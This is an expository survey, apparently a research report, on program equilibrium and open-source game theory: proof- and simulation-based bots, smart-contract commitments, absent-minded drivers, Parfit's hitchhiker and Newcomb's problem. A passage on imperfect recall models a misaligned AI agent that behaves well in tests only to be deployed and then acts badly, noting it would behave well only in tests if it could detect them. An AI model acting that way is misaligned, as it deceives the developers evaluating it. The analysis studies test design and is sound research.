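- A defector gets 14 and the pirates who didn't defect get nothing. If all three defect, only the first two get 14.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- A single lawyer costs the pirate who hired them 1 piece if nobody defects, and makes no difference if somebody does.

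Two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by hiring lawyers, so a payoff of 10 each is above the minmax value. Both Tennenholtz's programs and simulation with shared random numbers can sustain that outcome.

Now suppose each program draws its own sequence, and the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using the random number just after the one that ends the count. That number stays the same in every simulation that another program runs, so the other program finds either defection in all the earlier rounds or cooperation in all of them. It finds cooperation with probability 1/4, whatever the first pirate actually does.

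If the others respond to defection by hiring lawyers, there is a 9/16 chance that both do so, in which case the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise the first pirate averages 13, for an overall average of 10.75. If they respond by defecting, the first pirate averages about 10.66. Both averages are more than 10, and mixing the two punishments works no better, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues also describe in general which payoffs these programs can sustain. Suppose an agreement gives each player *j* the strategy *s*ⱼ, and gives player *i* an average payoff of *v*ᵢ. Player *i* might follow the agreement with probability 1 − *q* and play some other strategy *s*′ with probability *q*. A punishment plan *S*ⱼ tells player *j* how to respond to each action that *i* might take. Player *j* then follows the agreement with probability 1 − *q*, and with probability *q* applies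 *S*ⱼ to an action drawn separately from *s*′. All the players' draws are independent. The agreement can be an equilibrium only if, for each player *i*, some set of punishment plans satisfies

*u*ᵢ[(1 − *q*)*s*ᵢ + *q* *s*′, (1 − *q*)*s*ⱼ + *q* *S*ⱼ(*s*′) for every other player *j*] ≤ *v*ᵢ

for every *q* between 0 and 1 and every *s*′. Conversely, the payoffs are achievable if every such deviation costs player *i* at least *λq*, for some fixed positive *λ*. Only borderline cases remain between the two conditions. In Tennenholtz's construction, any change to a program's text triggers the full punishment, so the agreement only has to give each player their minmax value. Here it must also deter players who deviate only some of the time.

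A small trust game shows how demanding this is. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player then returns $4 or keeps everything. If the second player keeps everything with a small probability *q*, the first player's program withholds the money with the same probability, but independently. On average, the second player gains about $4*q* from keeping everything and loses about $2*q* from the withholding, so it earns more by occasionally keeping everything.

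Other simulation programs do better in this game. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. The second player's program returns the $4 without simulating anything, so there is no regress. If it sometimes kept the $4 instead, the first player would withhold the money about twice as often as with a single simulation, which is enough to deter the second player from doing so.

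But no program that uses its opponents' code only by running it can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof treats the depth of a program's simulations as the round the program is in, and it excludes programs that punish others by never halting.

1. Suppose the first pirate defects whenever its program is in round *t* or later, where *t* is the latest round it reaches with probability at least 3/4. Punishing it with defection fails, because it still averages at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5.
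2. The others must therefore hire lawyers. They can detect the defection only from round *t* + 1 or later, and the arithmetic requires the second pirate's program to get that far with probability at least 3/4.
3. The second pirate could then defect from round *t* + 1 onwards. By the same reasoning, the first pirate's program would have to reach round *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t*.

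Researchers don't yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness. They do have an answer for games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. In these games, each program's own random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give every player more than their minmax value. The game with the judge also has payoffs of this form, and cooperation in it is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

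### Proof and simulation together

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that if one player submits a program that searches for proofs and the other submits one that runs simulations, the two programs usually cooperate. Let *F* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with grounded FairBot, and *G* the statement that grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot whatever random numbers it draws.

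1. ⊢ □*G* → *F*, because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. ⊢ *F* → *G*, because grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot.
3. ⊢ □*G* → *G*, by the first two lines.
4. ⊢ *G*, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and grounded FairBot cooperates too. This argument can be formalized in PA despite the randomness if the random numbers are part of the program's input, because the proof only has to cover two cases, immediate cooperation and copying. CIMCIC has an easier task because it only has to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, which follows directly from grounded FairBot's code.

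PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with grounded FairBot, because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least *θ*. If *θ* is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If *θ* is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets an average payoff of 3ε, while grounded FairBot gets −ε. With ε at most 2/3 and a suitable *θ*, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four, so it doesn't form a cooperative equilibrium with any of them.

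The note ignores limits on proof length and running time, which matter in practice. Grounded FairBot doesn't need to analyze its opponent's code, so it can cooperate with a neural network or with code too complicated for DupocBot to prove anything about. But it has to wait for its opponent to finish, and if the opponent is a DupocBot that searches through every possible proof, that takes as long as the search. Proof-based programs can reach a conclusion without running the opponent, and if their axioms are sound they never cooperate with a defector, whereas Grounded FairBot does so with probability ε.

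*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to combine the two methods. The program edits a copy of its opponent's code so that every simulation of the program itself returns cooperation, then checks whether the edited code can still defect. The check is easy when the opponent is grounded FairBot, because the edited FairBot cooperates on both of its branches. The method fails when two copies of the new program meet. Neither contains a simulation to replace, so neither can establish that the other will cooperate, and both defect.

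## Can a game tree contain players who read each other

A game theorist could accept every result about readable programs and still deny that such programs require a new model. On this view, program equilibrium is ordinary equilibrium in a larger tree, and anyone who finds only defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has left some moves out of the tree. Selten likewise wanted theorists to include offers, signatures and penalties in the tree before solving it. Theorists can add programs to the tree in several ways, each of which captures a different part of what the programs do.

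### The program as an opening move

The simplest way to put such players in a game tree is to make the choice of program the first move. Row chooses at the root, which has one branch for each permitted program. Each branch leads to a node where Column chooses a program. Column hasn't seen Row's choice, so all of Column's nodes form one information set. Kovarik and colleagues note that this method turns any simultaneous game into a tree. If the players can choose only CooperateBot, DefectBot or CliqueBot, the tree has nine end points, and their payoffs come from the table of matches between those programs. Both players choosing CliqueBot is an equilibrium of this tree, as it is of the program game.

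So the theorist is right about Nash equilibria, but Selten's subgame perfection no longer excludes any of them. Column's nodes all lie in one information set, so the only subgame is the whole tree, and every Nash equilibrium of the whole tree is subgame-perfect. Suppose the two bakers submit programs without seeing each other's. Incumbent's program always fights after entry, and Entrant's always stays out. This pair is now subgame-perfect, because the tree has no node at which Incumbent sees the new shop and decides what to do. That is reasonable only if Incumbent can't replace the program after submitting it.

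The tree also doesn't show how the programs read each other. Each branch is labelled with a program, such as "FairBot", and each end point with a pair of payoffs, which the theorist has to work out separately. For two CliqueBots, comparing their source code is enough, but for two FairBots the theorist needs Löb's theorem. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues questioned expected two DupocBots to defect. They would have written 0, 0 where 2, 2 belongs, and concluded that DefectBot does at least as well as DupocBot against each of CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. Nobody can yet fill in the end point for DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, because the result depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

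Kovarik and colleagues point out that work on program games usually counts as players only the people who submit the programs. In this tree, those people choose without reading anything first. The programs do the reading, but they appear only as labels. The tree therefore shows who would gain by switching programs, but not how one program responds to another.

### Contracts that remove moves

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach put the commitments into the game tree. Their players commit using *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Everyone can read a contract, and nobody can change it after its owner deploys it.

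A player could write infinitely many contracts, but other players care only about which moves a contract rules out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach therefore represent each contract as a *cut*, which removes some of its owner's moves from the tree, along with everything that follows them. A cut must leave a way to finish the game from every node that remains. It must also respect information sets, so an owner who can't tell two nodes apart has to remove the same moves from both.

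A *contract move* is a node added above the game. It has one branch for each possible cut, including the cut that removes nothing, and each branch leads to a copy of the game without the removed moves. The result is an ordinary tree. If Incumbent has a contract move before the bakery game, the tree contains three copies of the game:

| Incumbent's contract | Entrant's best reply | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
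|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | Enter | 2 | 2 |
| Removes "fight" | Enter | 2 | 2 |
| Removes "accommodate" | Stay out | 0 | 4 |

The incumbent removes "accommodate" from its decision node and keeps the market. Its threat to fight is now part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because fighting is the only move left there.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that a single contract move always produces a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in 1934 in which a leading firm commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing its own. If *f*(*s*) is the follower's best reply to the strategy *s*, the leader picks the *s* that maximises

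*u*_leader(*s*, *f*(*s*))

The leader's strategy corresponds to a cut that removes the leader's other moves from the tree. Solving the remaining tree gives the follower's best reply. The proof covers only strategies without randomisation, and it assumes that no player gets the same payoff at two end points, so each best reply is unique.

In the simultaneous dilemma, a single contract doesn't change the outcome. If Row removes defection, Column defects and Row gets −1. If Row removes cooperation or nothing, both defect and get 0. Row would like to promise to cooperate only if Column does, but can't do so by removing moves, because Row has a single node and doesn't see Column's move. Giving the contract to Column instead doesn't help. Column's two nodes form one information set, so Column can't keep only cooperation at one and only defection at the other.

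If Column can see Row's move, one contract is enough. Column removes defection from the node that follows Row's cooperation. Row then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both cooperate.

### Two contracts in order

Now give both players a contract in the simultaneous dilemma, with Row's first. The theorist builds this tree from the bottom. Column's contract move leads to three copies of the dilemma: one in which Column can choose either action, one in which Column can only cooperate, and one in which Column can only defect. Contracts are public, so Row knows which copy it is in and has a separate information set in each. Row's contract can therefore remove different moves in different copies. Row picks this one:

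> If Column's contract has removed defection, remove my defection. Otherwise, remove my cooperation.

Column gets 2 by removing defection and at most 0 with any other contract, so Column removes defection and both cooperate. Row can't do better, because to get 3 Row would need Column to accept −1, and Column can always get at least 0 by defecting.

This is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*. The leader announces which strategy it will play for each strategy the follower might choose, and the follower then chooses knowing this. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that two contract moves in a two-player game always lead to this equilibrium. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate it with Britain's letters of last resort, in which each new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government.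 The real letters are secret, but if every country could read every other's, a prime minister who acted first could announce that Britain would forbid retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would otherwise attack at once.

Row's contract works like a program that reads Column's. Column chooses its contract after reading Row's, and responds with a plain commitment to cooperate, which doesn't read Row's contract. In the program game, the players submit their programs without seeing each other's, and both programs can respond to what they read. Because players in the contract tree commit in order, it gives a single answer for the dilemma, whereas the program game also has an equilibrium in which both players submit DefectBot. In the bakery game, the answer depends on who commits first, since Incumbent gets 4 by committing first but only 2 if Entrant has already committed to enter.

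Cuts also leave out the wording of a contract. A contract that removes defection does so however Column writes it, so a stray space can't ruin the agreement as it does for CliqueBot. But on a real blockchain, Row's contract would have to determine what Column's does, and Rice's theorem rules out a method that always succeeds. Landis and Schwartzbach answer that a threatening contract doesn't need such a method, because it can require the other player to deploy one exact text. This brings back CliqueBot's reliance on matching texts, though it does less harm here because Column can read the required text before deploying anything.

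### Solving the larger tree

The simultaneous dilemma has 4 end points. Adding Column's contract move raises the number to 8, and adding Row's contract move above Column's raises it to 144. In general, one contract can make the tree exponentially larger than the original, and every further contract adds another exponential. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach therefore looked for ways to find the equilibrium without drawing the whole tree.

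They found one for games with two contracts and perfect information. It works back from the end points and records, at each node, which outcomes the first player to commit can bring about. With two players and two moves at each node, the rules are:

- At an end point, record that outcome.
- At a node of the player who commits second, keep an outcome from one branch if the other branch offers something worse for that player.
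- At a node of the player who commits first, keep everything from both branches. Add any outcome further down that the second player prefers to something already kept.

An example is the dilemma in which Column sees Row's move and Row commits first. After Row cooperates, Column can get 2 or 3, so only the outcome with 3 stays on the list. After Row defects, only mutual defection stays. At the root, Row keeps both of these outcomes and adds mutual cooperation, because Column prefers its 2 to the 0 from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is Row's best outcome on the list, so Row threatens to defect unless Column commits to answering cooperation with cooperation. This procedure takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of end points.

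Other cases are harder, as Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's results for games without randomisation show:

| Contracts | Information | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Perfect | At most proportional to nodes × end points |
| Three | Perfect | NP-complete, by conjecture |
| One, with three players | Imperfect | NP-complete |
| Any number | Perfect | PSPACE-hard |

A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but every known method of finding an answer can take exponential time. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard and probably harder.

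The proof for one contract turns a logic circuit into a game tree. The contract sets each input of the circuit to true or false, and information sets ensure that each input has the same value everywhere it is used. The preferences of the other two players reproduce the circuit's gates. To find the best contract, the first player must find inputs that make the circuit output "true", which is a standard NP-complete problem. With more contracts, some players try to make the output true and others try to make it false.

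A theorist can therefore define the larger tree without being able to solve it. This weakens its predictions about real players, who can't be expected to play an equilibrium that nobody can compute.

### Games that contracts don't change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if giving players contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The simplest case is a game in which all the players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it. One contract is enough to change the equilibrium payoffs in the bakery game, while the simultaneous dilemma takes two.

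Resilience to a larger number of contracts implies resilience to any smaller number. This is harder to prove than it sounds, because an extra contract can undo the effect of another. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example with three players, here called Ida, Jon and Kim. Ida goes left or right. If she goes left, Kim moves last, and if she goes right, Jon does. The numbers are only each player's ranking of the outcomes, with 4 the best.

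| Moves | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida left, Kim left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ida left, Kim right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ida right, Jon left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ida right, Jon right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, Ida goes right and Jon goes left, which is the best outcome for both Jon and Kim. If Ida gets a contract and then Jon gets one, Ida commits to go left unless Jon commits to go right. If Jon refuses, Ida goes left, Kim goes right, and Jon gets 1. So Jon commits to go right, which gives him 2 and Ida 4.

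Kim drops from 4 to 1. If she has a contract before the other two, she can prevent this by committing to go left whenever Ida makes the threat. Jon would then get 3 by refusing, so the threat fails. But a contract that comes after the other two doesn't help her. Once Jon has refused, Kim does better by going right, and Jon knows this when he decides. Landis and Schwartzbach prove in general that a contract added at the end can't restore the original equilibrium.

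They also examine two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In one, both sides pay a deposit and the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item. If the buyer disputes the delivery, a program checks the item against the fingerprint. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. A seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct delivery. The buyer complies, because they still gain $20 after losing the deposit and would gain nothing by refusing. The seller receives the same amount as in an honest sale, so the attack suits a seller who wants to hurt the buyer. The other scheme uses an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. It is resilient, partly because a seller who provoked a false dispute might lose that dispute.

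*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a more profitable attack involving cryptocurrency exchanges, which it models as a row of ice-lolly sellers whom a buyer passes one after another. If the buyer loses a tenth of the lolly's value by waiting for the next seller, the first seller can normally charge only that tenth. With contracts, the first seller can force the others to commit to exorbitant prices and then charge the full value. Landis and Schwartzbach don't think anyone could carry out this attack on current blockchains, partly because the contracts can use only a limited set of instructions.

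### A simulation as an earlier visit

Some programs read their opponents by running them. When Column's program simulates Row's, Row's program receives the same input as in the real match. A game tree can represent this by placing Row's simulated choice above the real one and putting both in the same information set. Row's program then chooses twice, and its input doesn't show which choice is the real one.

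Trees of this kind lack perfect recall, and game theorists traditionally set them aside. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, returned to them with the example of a driver who leaves a bar at night and needs to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. His two decision nodes lie on the same path and share an information set, which Piccione and Rubinstein call *absentmindedness*.

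A fixed plan must name the same action at both exits. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver instead continues with probability *p* at each exit, he averages

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing one coin at the bar to choose between the fixed plans can't give more than 1. So a behavior strategy can do better here than any mixed strategy, which Kuhn's theorem rules out for players with perfect recall.

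Puzzlingly, the driver may also want to change his plan without having learned anything new. Suppose he has decided always to continue, and arrives at an exit, as he knew he would. He is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 2 on average, more than the 1 he will get from his plan. The best plan has the same problem. Under it, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so when he arrives at an exit, he thinks he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he now chooses a new *p* for this exit and any later one, the best *p* is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

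Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are consistent if the driver at an exit can change only his present choice. If he is at the first exit and continues, following his plan at the second gives him 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. If he is at the second exit, continuing gives him 1. Since he is at the first exit with probability 0.6, continuing averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise find that the best plan is consistent if they treat the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker.

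Researchers now use such trees to model tests of AI systems. A computer doesn't have to forget anything, but *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that developers often have reasons to make one forget. For example, an AI agent tested in simulation may have to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a misaligned agent that gets 10 for a bad action after deployment and 1 for a good one. If it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 because the developer doesn't deploy it.

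Suppose the developer always runs exactly *n* tests, and the agent acts well with probability *g* each time. The agent averages

*g*ⁿ[*g* + 10(1 − *g*)] = *g*ⁿ(10 − 9*g*)

With no tests, the misaligned agent does best by always acting badly. With one test, its best probability of acting well, *g*, is about 0.56. With two it is about 0.74, and with nine or more the agent always acts well. The tests therefore discipline the agent, making it act well more often even though its preferences haven't changed. They also screen agents, because an agent that prefers the good action always passes, while the misaligned agent facing two tests passes both only about 55% of the time. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study the same two effects when the developer can neither punish the AI nor restrict its options.

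All this requires that the agent can't tell a test from the real task. If it can, the information set splits in two and the agent behaves well only in tests. Tewolde and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests.

Some standard results also fail when players can be absentminded. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that a lone player with perfect recall never needs to randomise, whereas the driver does. Games between forgetful players may have no equilibrium in behavior strategies. According to *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), this can happen even with two players, two options at each decision and directly opposed interests. Finding the best plan for one forgetful player is NP-hard. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver that guarantees the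 best plan failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes. Faster methods, which look only for a plan that the player can't improve by changing a single decision, handled trees with millions of nodes. They also found the best plan in the reported cases where the solver had identified it.

### When the players simulate each other

In a test, only one side simulates the other. The joint-simulation device of Kovarik and colleagues lets both players watch a simulation of their match before they act. If the simulated players have no such device, both real players still defect, because anyone who has watched a simulation knows that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do.

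The result changes if the simulated players also have the device, as do the players they watch, and so on. To keep the chain finite, each further simulation has a small probability, say 1%, of not being run. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs. The tree begins with chance moves that determine the number of levels. The pair in the deepest simulation then acts first, followed by the pair that watched it, and so on up to the real players. A pair that has watched two rounds can't tell whether it is real or a simulation that others are watching.

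Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to a repeated one. If the device runs each further simulation with probability *p*, the probability of exactly *n* simulated rounds before the real one is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*). As with grounded FairBot, the probability of another round acts as the discount factor, so permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if *p* is at least 1/3. The players' own reasoning gives the same probabilities, so if *p* = 0.99, a player about to act should think there is a 1% chance that the action is real.

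This tree avoids the driver's puzzle because no two actual decisions on the same path share an information set. When players act, they know how many rounds they have watched, and on any path only one pair has watched exactly that many. The simulations finish in a definite order, from the innermost outwards, so players who simulate each other in this way fit into an ordinary tree.

The tree still depends on simulations that players can't recognise. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy to arrange in simple cases. Two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and returns an amount to donate. Since the programs have no other contact with the world, they can't tell which run is real. If each program had to make the payment through its owner's online bank account, the third party would also have to build a convincing copy of the bank's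 system.

### Each choice waiting on the other

Programs that search for proofs don't produce such a sequence. FairBot doesn't run its opponent, so no innermost run finishes first. In an ordinary game, two decisions may be independent, or one may respond to the other. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* argues that readable code allows another relation, in which each player tries to respond to the other's decision. The post calls this a loop in strategic time, the order in which information flows.

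No ordering of moves can represent such a loop. A player can respond only to actions taken earlier on the path, so for Row and Column to respond to each other's actions, each player's node would have to come before the other's, which is impossible. According to the post, the same restriction applies in compositional game theory, which builds large games by wiring small ones together. In its diagrams, the consequences of an action can flow back to the player who chose it, but a later decision can't feed into an earlier one. The post's author suspects that this rule exists to exclude these loops.

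Some loops have no consistent solution. ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. When two copies play each other, a proof that they cooperate would make both defect. A sound formal system therefore contains no such proof, and both cooperate.

The tree in which players choose programs as their opening move is still valid despite the argument about loops. A program responds to its opponent's text, or to something it has proved about that text, and both texts exist before either program runs. The post itself suggests a similar repair for compositional game theory. A separate module would try to predict the opponent's output, and the player would respond to that prediction, which may be missing when no proof exists.

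Such a module also needs instructions on which prediction to look for. The post compares FairBot with RaifBot, which is CupodBot without a limit on its search. Two FairBots cooperate and two RaifBots defect. A diagram that showed only which action depends on which would be the same for both pairs, so we couldn't use it to predict this difference.

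## Is the choice made at the node or when the program is written

Two people can agree about every program game so far and still disagree about how a player should act. One thinks a player at a node should take the move with the highest payoff there, while the other thinks the player already made the choice by becoming an agent whose code the others could read. A misunderstanding about payoffs often complicates this disagreement.

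### Payoffs for actions and payoffs for code

A program game rewards players for their actions, though it can seem to reward them for their code. The payoffs are still those of the base game, so if Row switches to a different program and neither action changes, neither payoff changes. But Row's code can affect Column's action, as it does when Column has submitted CliqueBot.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) defines its games in the same way. Each owner submits a policy, the policies observe how much they differ and choose actions, and the base game determines the payoffs. If the observation is always the same, a policy learns nothing about its opponent, and the equilibria are exactly those of the base game. Code therefore matters only through what the other side learns from it. Similarly, Duclaux and colleagues prove that two programs that ignore what they learn form a program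 equilibrium exactly when their actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game, however much of the code is visible.

If a sponsor paid a bonus of 5 to anyone whose program doesn't contain the letter "e", two programs that always play the same actions could earn different amounts. Tennenholtz also ties a payoff to code, giving owners of faulty programs less than any payoff in the base game, but only to keep such programs out. A problem with payoffs for code can't show that one way of choosing actions is better than another, because the sponsor could just as easily have rewarded programs that do contain the letter. Cooperative programs do well because other players respond to what those programs will do, not because a sponsor rewards their code.

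### The hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, separates the two views of when a player chooses. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert without money and could take them to town, where the traveller could withdraw 1,000 and pay for the ride. Rescue is worth 1,000,000 to the traveller. The trip costs the driver 100, so the driver gains 900 if the traveller pays and loses 100 otherwise. Before deciding, the driver reads the traveller's face or, if the traveller is a program, its code.

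| Driver's move | Traveller's move in town | Traveller gets | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | none | 0 | 0 |
| Drive | Pay | 999,000 | 900 |
| Drive | Keep the money | 1,000,000 | −100 |

Backward induction starts in town, where the traveller gets 1,000 more by keeping the money. The driver can work this out and prefers 0 to −100, so the driver leaves and the traveller gets 0.

The driver reads the traveller's program before deciding whether to drive to town. If the program pays, the driver takes the traveller to town, and the traveller gets 999,000. If it keeps the money, the driver leaves the traveller in the desert, and the traveller gets 0. The payoffs still depend only on the actions, since a traveller whose program keeps the money would get the full 1,000,000 if the driver misread the program and drove to town.

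The driver doesn't need to be certain of payment. If the traveller pays with probability *q*, the driver averages

900*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q* − 100

This is positive when *q* is above 0.1. A program that pays with probability 0.11 therefore also gets the ride, and averages 999,890. (A driver who could make commitments too might hold out for full payment.)

A game tree has the same outcome as the program game once it includes the moment when the program becomes binding. Suppose the traveller has a contract move, of the kind Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach add to trees, before the driver decides. If the traveller uses it to remove "keep the money", the driver drives and the traveller gets 999,000. Any other contract leaves the traveller with 0. The two models also have the same outcome if the traveller can replace the program on arrival and the driver knows it. The program then binds the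 traveller no more than a promise would, so the driver leaves. The outcomes differ only while nobody has specified whether the traveller can still choose in town.

A choice can be open in two senses. The traveller, or somebody else, may still be able to change the program. Whether they can depends on the machine and the people who control it, and it determines which tree to draw. Or the choice may be open only because the program hasn't finished its calculations. Suppose a program waits until it reaches town, compares 1,000,000 with 999,000 and keeps the money. Its code already determines that result in the desert, and the driver can make the same comparison there, so putting off the decision doesn't help a traveller whose code the driver can read.

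### Gauthier's dispositions and Binmore's objection

Philosophers and economists have had much the same argument about people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared *straightforward maximisers*, who always choose the action with the highest payoff, with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, because that disposition brings the highest payoff anyone can practically get from dealing with similar people. Second, once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier concluded that self-interested people have reason to comply with moral rules voluntarily.

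As the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel notes, Gauthier's agents choose a disposition to choose actions, which is close to choosing a program. If the agents can see each other's dispositions, the Prisoner's Dilemma with this report's usual payoffs supports the first step, because two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 2 each, while every other pair defects and gets 0.

Real people are at best partly readable, or *translucent*. Suppose a share *s* of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *a*, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator with probability *m*, cooperates, and gets −1 while the other gets 3. The average payoffs are then:

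- constrained maximiser: 2*sa* − (1 − *s*)*m*
- straightforward maximiser: 3*sm*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better when *a* is more than twice *m*. If only a tenth are, *a* has to be more than six times *m*.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved Gauthier's own model by allowing for accidental exploitation of this kind, but held that the argument still works only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers, not for a population in which everyone chooses rationally. The calculation above has the same limitation, because it takes *s* as given. If everyone else is a straightforward maximiser, *s* is 0 and a lone constrained maximiser averages −*m*. Visible dispositions make cooperation possible in this model, but don't explain how it starts.

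The economist Ken Binmore raised a more basic objection in *Playing Fair* (1994), which is that a theorist can't assume a disposition that nobody would act on. Suppose Row has correctly recognised Column as a cooperator. Row still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If Row is free to choose and cares only about these payoffs, Row defects, and an observer would see a disposition to defect. If Row isn't free to choose, the theorist should include in the game whatever took that freedom away.

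Binmore (2006) also doubts that people can read dispositions. The idea that involuntary facial expressions reliably reveal how someone will act goes back at least to Charles Darwin, who examined it at length and rejected it. According to Binmore, game theorists reject it for much the same reasons and call it the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy".

The best reply on Gauthier's behalf is to question Binmore's standard of rationality. People who would defect at the last moment don't get the chance, because others see it coming. They end up with 0 where constrained maximisers get 2, so they do worse by the measure they are trying to maximise. If they respond by sincerely adopting a different standard, they will act on it when the time comes. Binmore can answer that this shows why someone would want to be bound, but not that a person who is still free has any reason to give up the extra payoff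 from defecting.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects to the claim that it is always rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire. He imagines that you and I are on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You regularly threaten to explode a bomb, hoping to make me your slave, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats, which was the best disposition for me to have. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If the claim is true, I should refuse and let us both die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

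The two cases differ in a way that a revised principle could use. A traveller who pays the driver is still far better off than one who was never disposed to pay. On the island, I die if I act on the disposition, which is worse than losing a coconut.

Binding, readable code removes most of the reason for the dispute. It meets Binmore's objection because the owner made an earlier move, and the program will follow its instructions whatever the owner would prefer in town. It also produces the cooperation Gauthier wanted, but it doesn't establish his second step. The program pays because it has no alternative, which doesn't show that an agent with an alternative should pay. The practical question changes from whether people can read faces to whether the code the driver read is the code that runs in town. If an agent can rewrite itself on the way there, Binmore's objection applies again.

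### What Newcomb's problem adds

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that someone has already predicted. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) describes a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Yet people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

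The predictor responds to what you will do, not to how your code looks. Two programs that reason in completely different ways but both take one box will both find the million. In this respect the predictor is like the driver. But the traveller in town already knows that the driver has made the trip, whereas you don't know what is in the opaque box. This difference separates three theories of rational choice:

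| Theory | What it compares | Newcomb's problem | Traveller in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | What each action would bring about | Take both boxes | Keep the money |
| Evidential decision theory | What you would expect if you learned that you had taken each action | Take one box | Keep the money |
| Functional decision theory | What would follow if your decision procedure gave each answer, wherever someone runs or predicts it | Take one box | Pay |

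Causal decision theory treats both the contents of the boxes and the rescue as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is good evidence that the million is there. But paying in town can't be evidence of a rescue the traveller already knows about, so it is just a loss of 1,000. Under functional decision theory, the traveller's decision procedure also affects the driver's prediction, so a traveller who follows this theory pays even after the rescue.

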